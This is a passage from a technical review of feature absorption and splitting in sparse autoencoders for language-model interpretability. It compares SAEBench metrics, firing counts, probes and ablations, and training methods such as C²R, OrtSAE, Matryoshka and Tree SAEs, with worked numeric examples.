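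This sensitivity also lets small accidental overlaps add up, because SAEBench's default settings require no minimum contribution from the other latents and no minimum similarity to the probe. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the S direction and the main latent contributes 9.9 of them. Unrelated latents add 3 units and subtract 2.9, for a total of 10. The score counts only positive contributions, so it is 3/(9.9 + 3), or 23%, although the main latent is almost perfect. If the main latent had contributed all 10 units, the score would be zero.

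SAEBench also has a stricter measure. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists its outputs, which include the number of split latents and separate averages for the absorption fraction and full absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with width for every type of dictionary, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased at higher L0. ReLU dictionaries had the worst absorption scores.

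### Counting firings instead

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives the most direct comparison between firing counts and a probe. The researchers used the same 36 Gemma dictionaries from SAEBench that they had used to order latents. Half were ReLU and half TopK, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six sparsity levels for each width. A probe identified the first letter of 95.8% of test tokens, so the activations clearly contained this information.

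For each letter, they chose one or more parent latents whose encoder directions were close to the probe's. They called any other latent a child if at least half of the tokens on which it fired started with the letter. They then measured absorption with the probe and, separately, with firing counts. The two methods compare with the earlier ones as follows:

| Measure | Condition on the main or parent latents | Evidence that another latent has taken over | Requirements |
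|---|---|---|---|
| Original absorption rate | All silent | One latent has by far the largest ablation effect and some similarity to the probe | Labels, probe, ablations |
| SAEBench absorption fraction | Write less of the probe's direction than the activation contains | Other latents write some of that direction | Labels, probe |
| Probe rule on the 36 dictionaries | All silent | One latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction and has a cosine of at least 0.025 with it | Labels, probe |
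| Firing count | All silent | A child latent fires | Labels |

Across the 18 TopK dictionaries, the firing count and the probe rule correlated at 0.975. The correlation rose to 0.993 when the researchers also chose the parent latents without the probe, by comparing each latent's average strength on the letter's tokens and on other tokens. When labels are available, simple counts can therefore identify the TopK dictionaries with the most absorption.

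Both measures count only tokens on which the parent latents are inactive, so some of this agreement follows from their definitions. The range of dictionaries also increases the agreement. Nine of the 18 had an L0 of 160 or more, and their average absorption rates were all 2.4% or lower, while the widest dictionaries reached 22–32% at an L0 of 20–40. A measure that only separated sparse dictionaries from dense ones would therefore correlate well with absorption. The result also doesn't show that the counts identify the right tokens or the right absorbing latents within a dictionary.

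The agreement may be weaker for ReLU dictionaries. In one with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 187, absorption was 3% by the firing count and 12% by the probe rule. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3% is an average over letters and the 12% is calculated over all tokens pooled together.

#### Gaps that no other latent fills

The researchers also tested whether a parent's missed tokens alone are enough to detect absorption. The share of a letter's tokens that the parent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation was 0.95 when they counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired. They treated a latent as associated with a letter if the letter was at least five times as common among the latent's tokens as among all tokens, and they excluded latents nested inside the parent.

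The difference came mainly from ReLU dictionaries with a low L0. When L0 was below about 50, the parent latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the rest. These dictionaries had failed to learn a letter latent, which is a different fault from absorption. The 0.15 result therefore depends on including them, and missed tokens alone might have tracked absorption much better among the TopK dictionaries.

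A parent latent sometimes misses a word because the model represents the concept weakly, not because another latent has absorbed it. For example, Gemma only weakly represents the first letter of Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-". Of 84 such verbs that the probe detected and the parent latent missed, only one was absorbed.

ReLU dictionaries had the worst scores in SAEBench's comparison, but under the stricter probe rule, none had an absorption rate above 7.8% when averaged over the 26 letters. The two measures can differ because a dictionary that spreads a letter's direction thinly over many latents can have a high absorption fraction even if no single latent supplies 40% of it.

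#### The work done by the labels

The firing count needs labels. Researchers use them to choose the parent latent, to decide which other latents are its children, and to know when the parent should have fired. Without labels, the rule would count every token on which one latent fires and another does not, which is true of most pairs of sparse latents most of the time. A high correlation in this test is therefore not evidence that unlabelled co-occurrence can find absorption. Finding absorption without labels would need another source of evidence, such as ablations.

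### How the relation changes with L0

The table below shows five of the 36 dictionaries. The last column gives the average number of letters for which the first parent latent fires on at least half of the tokens.

| Dictionary | P(parent given child) | Tokens with only a child active | Absorbed by the probe rule | Letters covered by the first parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.65 | 2% | 4% | 1.0 |
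| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 160 | 0.91 | 4% | 3% | 1.0 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 640 | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents, L0 of 187 | 0.65 | 3% | 12% | 0.9 |

The probe figures here pool all tokens, so letters with many tokens count for more than they do in the averages over letters above. This is why the ReLU dictionary's 12% can exceed the maximum average of 7.8%.

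In the widest TopK dictionaries, the firing pattern of the same kind of parent-child pair changes greatly as L0 rises. At an L0 of 40, the child usually fires without its parent. At 160, the parent is almost always active too, as in a clean hierarchy. At 640, the parent fires nearly every time the child does, but it also fires on most tokens for several other letters. A conditional probability of 0.99 then reflects the parent's breadth more than its relation to the child. The researchers conclude that absorption, hierarchy and latents with several meanings are stages of one relation, and that any description of a dictionary's structure should state its L0.

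The results support Peng and colleagues' suggestion that setting the limit on active latents too low is a major cause of lost parents. Their evidence came from embeddings of whole texts, while these dictionaries describe individual tokens in a language model. Width still matters at a low L0. At an L0 of 40, absorption rose from 4% with 4,000 latents to 41% with 65,000.

P(parent given child) alone is a poor measure of absorption. It is 0.65 in both the narrow TopK dictionary and the ReLU one, but the probe rule finds three times as much absorption in the ReLU dictionary. The probability is calculated over the children's firings, so it doesn't show how much of the letter those children cover.

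#### Why the parent is silent

A latent in a TopK dictionary can be inactive because its input is too low or because other latents have higher values. With 20 active latents allowed, the parent's value before selection was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where a child fired and the parent did not, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. So the parent usually responded to the letter, but stronger latents were selected instead.

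When the parent latent missed the cutoff, it was rarely close. With a limit of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents in a finished dictionary would seldom make the parent active. The near-absence of absorption at an L0 of 160 must come mostly from training with that limit.

#### Fragments of a narrower dictionary's latents

The researchers also looked for splitting by comparing dictionaries of different widths at similar sparsity. They took the set of tokens covered by a letter's latent in a dictionary of 4,000 latents. They counted a latent in a wider dictionary as a fragment if at least half of its tokens were in this set.

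| Wider dictionary | Median number of fragments | Share of the narrow latent's tokens covered | Fragments active per covered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 579 | 75% | 1.9 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 160 | 1,922 | 74% | 2.3 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents, L0 of 640 | 39,400 | 97% | 511 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents, L0 of 187 | 117 | 60% | 1.6 |

At an L0 of 40, hundreds of specific latents cover most of what one latent covered before. About two of them fire on each token, so they are not the exclusive pieces of a simple split. The researchers also looked for a single latent in the wider dictionary that fired on at least 90% of the tokens these latents covered together. The smallest such latent fired on about 11 times as many tokens as the whole group did, so no latent in the wider dictionary closely matched the group.

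At an L0 of 640, the latent from the narrower dictionary is probably so broad that more than half of the wider dictionary counts as fragments of it. A large number of fragments is therefore evidence of splitting only if the original latent was specific.

### Absorbing latents are seldom nested

In the usual account of absorption, a child such as "short" is nested inside a parent such as "starts with S". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested this on 7,067 absorbing latents from 31 dictionaries. It counted a latent as nested if the parent fired on at least 70% of the latent's tokens. None of the absorbing latents was nested, and in 99.99% of cases neither latent contained the other.

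Part of this result follows from the definition. If the "short" latent completely absorbs the S latent, the two never fire together, so "short" can't be nested inside the S latent even though every "short" token starts with S. The comparison with the labels is more informative, since it shows that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter. Many of these latents therefore represent something that overlaps with the letter without being a special case of it.

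In the TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, for example, the S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and the probe rule counted 486 of them as absorbed. Latent 2108 accounted for 306 of those. It fires on "stasis" and "stal", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", so it seems to detect the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Because 56% of its tokens start with S, it qualifies as a child under the firing count's 50% rule. A 60% cutoff would have excluded it and could have removed up to 306 absorbed tokens from the count.

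Most absorbing latents take over much less. They typically respond to one word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". In the TopK dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

Finding these latents from pairwise counts would be very hard. Suppose the parent fires on 3,000 of the 168,964 tokens in the test vocabulary and an absorbing latent fires on 30. If the two were independent, they would share about 0.5 tokens on average, and none about 59% of the time. The evidence for absorption becomes clear only after adding up the firings of many small latents, and here the labels show which ones to add.

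### Limits of the spelling test

#### Whether the model uses the labelled concept

A probe finds a direction that separates tokens by labels that people chose, but the model may use a somewhat different variable. In the 36-dictionary comparison, the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens closely matched the letter in only 5% of letter-dictionary pairs. More often, it fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It appears to mean roughly "B near the start".

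The hierarchy of labels didn't match the dictionaries' hierarchy either. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with T, but in one dictionary the smallest latent covering "tw" was the one for W. Across all dictionaries, the latent for a two-letter beginning was nested inside the latent for its first letter in only 0.3% of cases. In many of the other cases, the dictionary had no separate latent for the two-letter beginning. An absorption rate therefore depends on which human concept is used as the parent, and a gap in "starts with T" might not be a gap in the concept the latent represents.

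Chanin and colleagues' ablations partly answer this objection by showing that the model uses the S direction when it spells "short". SAEBench's version and the firing counts cover more layers and are easier to run, but they don't provide this evidence. They agree closely with a probe, but the probe is based on the same labels, so the agreement doesn't show that the probe or these measures have found a variable the model computes with.

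#### Whether spelling is typical

First letters are unusually convenient labels because each token has exactly one, it is never ambiguous, and it doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The 36-dictionary test used isolated tokens, so it could reveal only features of words and spelling. Concepts such as deception have no comparable list of correct cases.

Results can also change with the model. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia 160M, including on absorption, and suggest that small models represent spelling and other labelled concepts less reliably. If so, a poor score might be due to the model rather than the dictionary.

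*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the absorption test from letters to families of concepts. It replaced single latents with groups of latents that can together describe several dimensions of a feature. In GPT-2, these groups reduced absorption for concept families compared with an ordinary SAE of matched budget, but reconstruction was worse.

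Their work also points to a cause of splitting that doesn't need a parent and child. In Mistral-7B, the months form a ring, like the weekdays in GPT-2, and moving an activation around it changes the model's predictions about the calendar. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a dictionary can use only one latent at a time to represent a feature that varies over a plane, halving the permitted error at least doubles the minimum number of latents, up to a constant factor. A test based on one probe direction per concept could misclassify this splitting as absorption.

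#### Whether the scores are reliable

Chanin audited several of SAEBench's measures in 2026 but left out the absorption measure because it is meant to diagnose one fault, not to rate a dictionary overall. The audit covers k-sparse probing, which SAEBench uses to choose the main latents for its absorption test.

Chanin ran the probing test five times on the same Gemma dictionary with different random seeds. For a single run of each to reliably distinguish two dictionaries, their scores would have to differ by about 0.035 with probes using one latent, or 0.012 with five. On synthetic data, probing scores generally rose with the dictionaries' true quality. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 99% at detecting single features, even though some matched the true features much better than others.

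These figures come from other labelled datasets and measure accuracy instead of F1, so they don't measure the error in an absorption score. But they are close in size to the F1 gain of 0.03 used to decide whether a latent belongs to a split. If noise keeps the capital-L latent out of the main set, researchers could count the capital-L tokens as absorbed when the concept has only split.

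## Ablating latents and retraining dictionaries

Without labels showing where a latent should have fired, researchers can still switch off two latents that never fire together, one at a time, and check whether the effect on the model is the same. They can also train a dictionary to have less overlap among its latents and see whether it improves in other respects.

### Searching for absorption by its effects

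Under full absorption, the "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent never fire together, but both write the S direction. Ablating either one should therefore have similar effects on later layers. An automatic search for absorption could use this by finding pairs that never fire together, ablating each latent in turn, and keeping the pairs with similar effects.

Two constructed latents show the reasoning. As before, *s* and *t* have length one and are at right angles:

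| Latent | Encoder direction | Offset | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S latent | *s* − *t* | 0 | *s* |
| "Short" latent | *s* + *t* | −1 | *s* + *t* |

The activation vector for "sand" is *s*. The S latent fires at strength 1, and the "short" latent doesn't fire because its input is 1 − 1 = 0. The activation vector for "short" is *s* + *t*. The S latent's input is 1 − 1 = 0, and the "short" latent fires at 2 − 1 = 1. The two latents reconstruct both vectors perfectly and never fire together.

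Suppose a second dictionary takes this reconstruction as input and has a clean latent for each feature. Switching off the "short" latent on "short" removes *s* + *t*, which deactivates both clean latents. Switching off the S latent on "sand" deactivates only the clean S latent. The "short" latent therefore affects everything the S latent affects, plus the clean latent for *t*.

This works only if the second dictionary divides the concepts differently. If it absorbs the same features, each latent affects only its own copy and the two latents share no effect. A dictionary trained on the same layer with a different seed might be the best choice, because a later layer may already have computed something new from the features.

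Researchers tried the search on Gemma 2 2B, using one Gemma Scope dictionary to look for absorption and another from a later layer to measure effects. They measured co-occurrence over about a million prompts. For each latent, they recorded how switching it off changed every latent in the later dictionary, then compared these lists of changes by cosine similarity. The strongest individual effects looked sensible, since most connected latents with related meanings.

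The search did not reliably find absorption. If it had worked, the cosine similarities should have formed two peaks, one for absorbed pairs and one for the rest. There was no such division, and the researchers could find pairs that looked like absorption at both ends of the range. They also met three kinds of false alarm:

- Some pairs seemed unrelated, so their effects may have been similar by coincidence.
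- Some pairs did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt.
- Some pairs consisted of latents for single tokens. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama", for example, would never fire on the same token but would have similar effects.

More data might remove the coincidences. For the pairs that can fire together, the researchers suggest having a language model write test cases. Given "starts with E" and "related to pachyderms", it should produce "elephant". If the E latent did not fire on "elephant", that would be the kind of gap absorption produces. Neither remedy helps with "Barack" and "Obama", whose effects really are similar.

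Cosine similarity is also a poor measure, even in theory. In the constructed example, the S latent's effects on the clean S and "short" latents are (1, 0) and the "short" latent's are (1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71. Two latents that divide S-words into capital and lowercase, and write only *s*, would both have effects of (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. Ranking pairs by cosine would therefore put this harmless split above the absorbed pair. Absorption should make one latent's effects contain the other's, which a symmetric measure can't detect.

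The experiment also assumed that the absorbing latent's feature is a special case of the general one. In the first-letter tests, many absorbing latents only partly overlapped with the letter, like the one for "st" anywhere in a token. The same theory covers overlapping features such as "deception" and "Monday", which a dictionary might divide into "deception, but not on Monday", "Monday without deception" and "deception on Monday". The researchers did not test that case.

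Chanin and colleagues' ablation of the "short" latent succeeded because they knew from the labels to measure the model's score for the letter S. A list of effects on thousands of later latents mixes spelling with everything else a word influences.

### Pushing along a family's direction

Zhang and colleagues intervened on directions in Pythia 160M that are shared by whole families of concepts. They took these families, such as a category of fruit and its members, from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

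They had first tried a measure based on firings. For each of 50 families, they recorded which latent fired most strongly on each member, then calculated the share of members on which the most common of these latents was strongest. Their theory predicted that this share would fall as the penalty needed for merging rose. They had required a correlation of −0.6 or lower to count as success, but the result was +0.41. Family size explained most of this result. In a family with K members, some latent must be strongest on at least about 1/K of them, so small families score high regardless of the dictionary. According to the theory, small families also need a higher penalty to merge. A later measure based on decoder directions gave the predicted negative correlation, including on families held back for testing.

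For the intervention, they added a direction to the model's residual stream at layer 6 and measured the change in its raw score for the correct category, relative to other answers:

| Intervention | Median change |
|---|---|
| Add the parent's direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child's direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent's direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
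| Remove the parent's direction | −0.0086 |

The results with the reversed and random directions rule out a general effect of disturbing the model. But the parent's and the child's directions had the same effect, so the experiment can't show that the parent has a variable of its own. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, each child's direction includes the parent's, and this shared part could explain both effects. They propose repeating the test after removing the shared part, much as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent.

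The effects are also small. A change of 0.05 in the difference between two raw scores alters the odds between the two answers by about 5%. Removing the parent's direction had only a sixth of the effect of adding it. The model can evidently respond to the family direction but may not depend much on it in normal use.

### Groups of latents that fire together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed whole groups of latents at once. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts about countries, translations and verbs, and collected the five strongest latents at each token in every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers when their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. After removing latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a group.

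These groups are of little use for finding duplicates or absorption, because they link latents in different layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so two linked latents may represent the same feature at successive layers. But the groups are useful for testing whether latents that are active together also influence the model together.

The researchers switched off the group for something in the prompt and amplified a group for something else. Asked about China's language with the China group off and the Nigeria group amplified, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. They tried changing the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as "capital of") or both, and counted how often the model gave the answer they were aiming for:

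| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, using only the most influential latent for each concept or relation succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, so the groups carried information that no single latent did. The country-fact groups were also fairly specific, since switching one off left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. Groups for verbs were less specific, and switching them off reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

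However, Deng and colleagues chose the groups partly by their effects. For country facts, they switched off candidate groups and kept those that changed the answers in the most suitable way. For the other tasks, they usually combined several influential groups. The success rates therefore don't show that co-activation alone would have found the right latents. Intervening on a group also changes more latents, in more layers, than the single-latent baseline does.

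A small experiment on GPT-2 Small tested the grouping more directly. It used 100 prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and 175 latents from one layer that contributed to the answer on every prompt. Latents went into the same group if their contributions rose and fell together across prompts. If each group worked as a unit, suppressing several latents from one group should do more damage than suppressing the same number from different groups, but there was no apparent difference.

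At a moderate strength, suppressing more latents did more damage, but when the total amount of suppression stayed constant, suppressing more latents did less damage. An apparent advantage from the choice of group can therefore come from the size of the intervention. This was one task in one layer, so it doesn't overturn Deng and colleagues' results. To rule out this explanation, they would need to compare their groups with others of the same size and influence, chosen without using co-activation.

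### What a shared effect shows

If switching off either of two latents changes the output in the same way, later layers must respond to something that both latents write. Firing counts can't show this, because they would be the same if the model ignored both latents. But a shared effect doesn't prove that the two latents represent the same variable. Different variables can influence the same output, as with "Barack" and "Obama", and any two overlapping directions can have a similar effect.

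The result of an ablation also depends on how the dictionary has divided the activation. Consider the alternative dictionaries from Peng and colleagues' identity, which all rebuild "short" as *s* + *t*. Suppose that a later layer reads only the S direction:

| "Short" latent writes | Effect of switching it off on the S reading |
|---|---|
| *t* − *s* | Rises from 1 to 2 |
| *t* | Stays at 1 |
| *t* + 0.5*s* | Falls from 1 to 0.5 |
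| *t* + *s* | Falls from 1 to 0 |

The model is the same in every row, and each ablation correctly measures the latent it removes. Removing the latent leaves the S reading unchanged only in the dictionary where that latent writes *t*. Researchers can therefore use ablation to favour a clean dictionary over an absorbed one, which they can't do with firing counts or reconstruction. But they must already know that the S reading is a separate output and that "short" should influence it only through the parent. They have that knowledge for first letters but not for most concepts.

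### Training a dictionary to overlap less

If co-occurrence reveals faults, a dictionary with less of it might be better. Levinson tested this by training a small second SAE alongside the main one. Like Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE, it tries to rebuild the main dictionary's decoder directions from a few parts. The main dictionary then incurs a penalty for each direction that the second SAE can rebuild easily:

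$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

d_i is latent i's decoder direction, and d̂_i is the second SAE's reconstruction of it. The penalty p_i is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by σ². The average of p_i, multiplied by a weight λ₂, is added to the usual loss. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the second, so the second SAE keeps adapting as the main SAE's decoder directions change.

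The penalty acts on directions and never uses firing counts. Levinson used the average absolute value of phi to choose among nine settings for a GPT-2 Large dictionary. The changes relative to an ordinary dictionary were:

| Penalty weight λ₂ | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% |

The strongest penalty raised phi at all three values of σ², although Levinson states that the effect grows steadily with the weight. That penalty also raised the reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson explains that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when the data justify their similarity.

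#### How large the improvement was

The 7.5% reduction depends heavily on the baseline. The ordinary dictionary used for comparison had an average absolute phi of 0.00227, but four other ordinary dictionaries averaged about 0.00215. The best penalised dictionary had about 0.00210, only about 2% below that average, and the other eight settings would all be above the average. Levinson points out that the four runs differed very little, which makes the original baseline's higher value harder to dismiss as chance. A fair comparison would need several penalised runs and several ordinary ones, all measured the same way.

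Description scores provide separate evidence. They measure how well a language model can use a description of a latent to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%. When Levinson matched latents between the two dictionaries, the latent from the penalised dictionary scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. With more than 20,000 pairs, this is unlikely to be chance, but the penalty made little difference for a typical latent.

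Scores are also mixed for the examples chosen to show cleaner meanings. The ordinary dictionary's "too" latent scored 0.727, while the two latents for its separate senses, "excessively" and "also", scored 0.681 and 0.174. For "let", only one of three more specific latents scored higher than the original, by 0.005. Separating two senses can be an improvement even if the descriptions get worse, but then there isn't good evidence that such separations raised the average score.

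The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised next-token prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary dictionary.

The results for Gemma 2 9B were inconclusive. The dictionaries had not finished training, and the co-occurrence scan was underpowered. Changes in phi were small and mixed, though the strongest penalty again raised phi. Levinson chose the setting that had worked best for GPT-2 Large, which raised description scores by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents.

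One Gemma example suggests that the penalty can also leave redundancy. One latent for food and two for web browsers replaced a single latent for "cookies". The two browser latents had phis of 0.875 and 0.621 with the original. The squares of these phis add up to 1.15, so the two latents must overlap, as the two "too" latents do.

### Why a lower score can mean a worse dictionary

Average absolute phi falls when a dictionary loses duplicates, but it can also fall when a good dictionary gets worse. The made-up pairs from 10,000 tokens show how:

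| Change | Absolute phi before | Absolute phi after |
|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates become one latent | 0.94 | No pair left |
| A child absorbs its parent | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A parent disappears, leaving two exclusive children | 0.76, 0.61 and 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the parent fires on 1,000 tokens and its children on 600 and 400 of them. A faithful dictionary may need all three latents if the model uses both the general concept and the specific ones. But deleting the parent removes the two highest correlations and so lowers the average. Training or selecting dictionaries for low co-occurrence therefore rewards absorption and exclusive splitting as well as the removal of duplicates.

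A penalty on positive phi alone would have the same fault, because absorption turns a positive value into a slightly negative one. Levinson reports that the new training mainly reduced the positive values and left the negative ones mostly unchanged. This is consistent with removing accidental overlap, but clean parent-child pairs also have positive phi, so absorption could also explain the drop. Levinson did not measure absorption, and description scores seldom reveal it.

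Levinson's penalty may discourage absorption. An absorbing "short" latent writes *s* + *t*, which a second SAE could rebuild easily if it had parts for *s* and *t*. The penalty and the statistic used to choose its settings could then favour different dictionaries. Measuring absorption in all nine settings would show whether the setting with the lowest phi also had the least absorption.

### Changing the directions or the training groups

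Other methods are meant to reduce absorption without using phi as a target. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises decoder directions that are too similar to their nearest neighbours. Matryoshka SAEs use nested groups, which discourage gaps in the general latents.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, combine a test of direction with a penalty calculated across a whole batch of inputs:

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \rho_{ij}^2\left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\right)$$

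Here m is the number of latents, and j is the latent whose decoder direction is closest to latent i's. ρ_ij is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. Z_i lists latent i's strengths across the batch, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Squaring the strengths over a batch can reverse the incentive that the L1 penalty creates. Take 900 S-words and 100 occurrences of "short", with every feature at strength 1 and decoder directions of length one:

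| | Clean pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 900 + 141 = 1,041 |
| Sum of batch lengths | 31.6 + 10 = 41.6 | 30 + 14.1 = 44.1 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, while the batch lengths favour the clean pair over some degrees of absorption but not all. By the condition that Jin and colleagues derive, the sum of lengths in this example is lowest when the child has absorbed a quarter of the parent's direction. The weight ρ² helps to correct this because it is zero when the two directions are at right angles, as in the clean pair. Jin and colleagues tested 4,555 absorbed pairs from their trained dictionaries, and the condition held for 88% of them.

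Jin and colleagues describe the method as penalising similar latents that are active together, but the formula adds the two lengths separately and has no term for joint firing. This is probably an advantage, because a penalty on joint firing would be highest for the clean pair, which fires together on "short", and zero for the absorbed pair.

#### Absorption and costs

Jin and colleagues trained five dictionaries of each type, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the table, the cosine is the average similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. The prediction score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output, where 1 is perfect.

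| Dictionary | Absorption | Cosine | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

All three methods reduced absorption considerably. Matryoshka SAEs had the least, even though their directions were more similar to each other than those of OrtSAE or C²R, so similarity between directions is not a good substitute for measuring absorption. The ranges for OrtSAE and C²R overlap here, but C²R also had less absorption than OrtSAE in single runs on another layer, on other training text and on two larger models.

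Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately. But the difference in the table is small, and at layer 20 of the same model the two had equal prediction scores. Matryoshka SAEs also need several reconstructions for each input, and their smallest groups can mix correlated features, a fault called hedging that absorption scores don't measure.

OrtSAE and C²R save time by comparing directions only within random blocks of 8,192 latents, once every five training steps. Jin and colleagues report roughly 10% extra training time. About 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.1% or less for the other two types.

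Doubling the weight of the C²R penalty reduced absorption further, from 5.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952. Removing ρ, so that the penalty no longer depended on direction, reduced absorption from 5.9% to 5.2% and raised the description score from 0.92 to 0.99, but the prediction score fell to 0.844. A dictionary can therefore score better on both absorption and descriptions while losing much of the information that the model needs.

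The methods with less absorption also did better when researchers used the methods' latents to change a classifier's behaviour. On a test of removing an unwanted association, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.117, C²R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035. This is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond spelling, but the test is one of a family that Chanin's audit found unreliable when many latents are switched off.

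### Requiring parents to fire

Cao and colleagues require some latents to co-occur instead of penalizing co-occurrence. Their Tree SAE assigns latents to parents during training and lets a child fire only when its parent does. Every assigned pair therefore has perfect activation coverage, meaning that the parent is active on all of the child's inputs. The child can't fully replace its assigned parent on those inputs, though the parent could still fire too weakly.

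The design of a Tree SAE guarantees perfect coverage, so perfect coverage is not evidence of a meaningful hierarchy. Earlier examples from Cao and colleagues, such as the time latent that fired weakly on political words, show that co-activation alone can't define a parent. Cao and colleagues therefore also train the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, which encourages each parent to contribute to its children's concepts. Some assigned parent-child pairs still fail their test of direction.

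Direction alone isn't enough to identify a parent latent either. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to find the concept behind a latent for "Monday". A latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the classifier's direction slightly better than the broader time latent did. Without firing counts, the prefix latent would have looked like the better parent. A plausible parent has to both fire on the child's inputs and write part of the child's concept.

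On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed activations more accurately. They also contained more parent-child pairs that passed both tests. Their main drawback was that more latents never fired, because a child assigned to an unsuitable parent gets little training. Moving these latents to parents that fire more often helped, but Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation.

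The gate can also create a new kind of error. If a parent fails to fire on an input where it should, none of its children can fire, even if one of them would otherwise have fired correctly. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that they represent different aspects of the parent's concept. But children that split the concept into mutually exclusive cases would also rarely fire together, so the low rate can't show whether the model uses the same divisions.

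### Keeping latents for their effect on the model

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that chooses which latents a new dictionary keeps by their estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions, rather than by co-occurrence. The estimate multiplies a latent's strength by the sensitivity of the prediction loss to the latent's decoder direction. After each round of training, the researchers keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, then train a new dictionary around that set.

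After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were important enough to stay in the set in both of the last two rounds. Dictionaries built around them improved on several SAEBench measures. This selection is tied more directly to the model than a low phi is, because it depends on how the model uses each direction.

But a latent can have a large effect and still have gaps. The method copies only the encoder directions from one round to the next and holds them fixed. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent's gap comes from its encoder direction, *s* − *t*, which stops the S latent from firing on "short". Selecting latents by effect could therefore carry an absorbed parent and its gap into each new dictionary.
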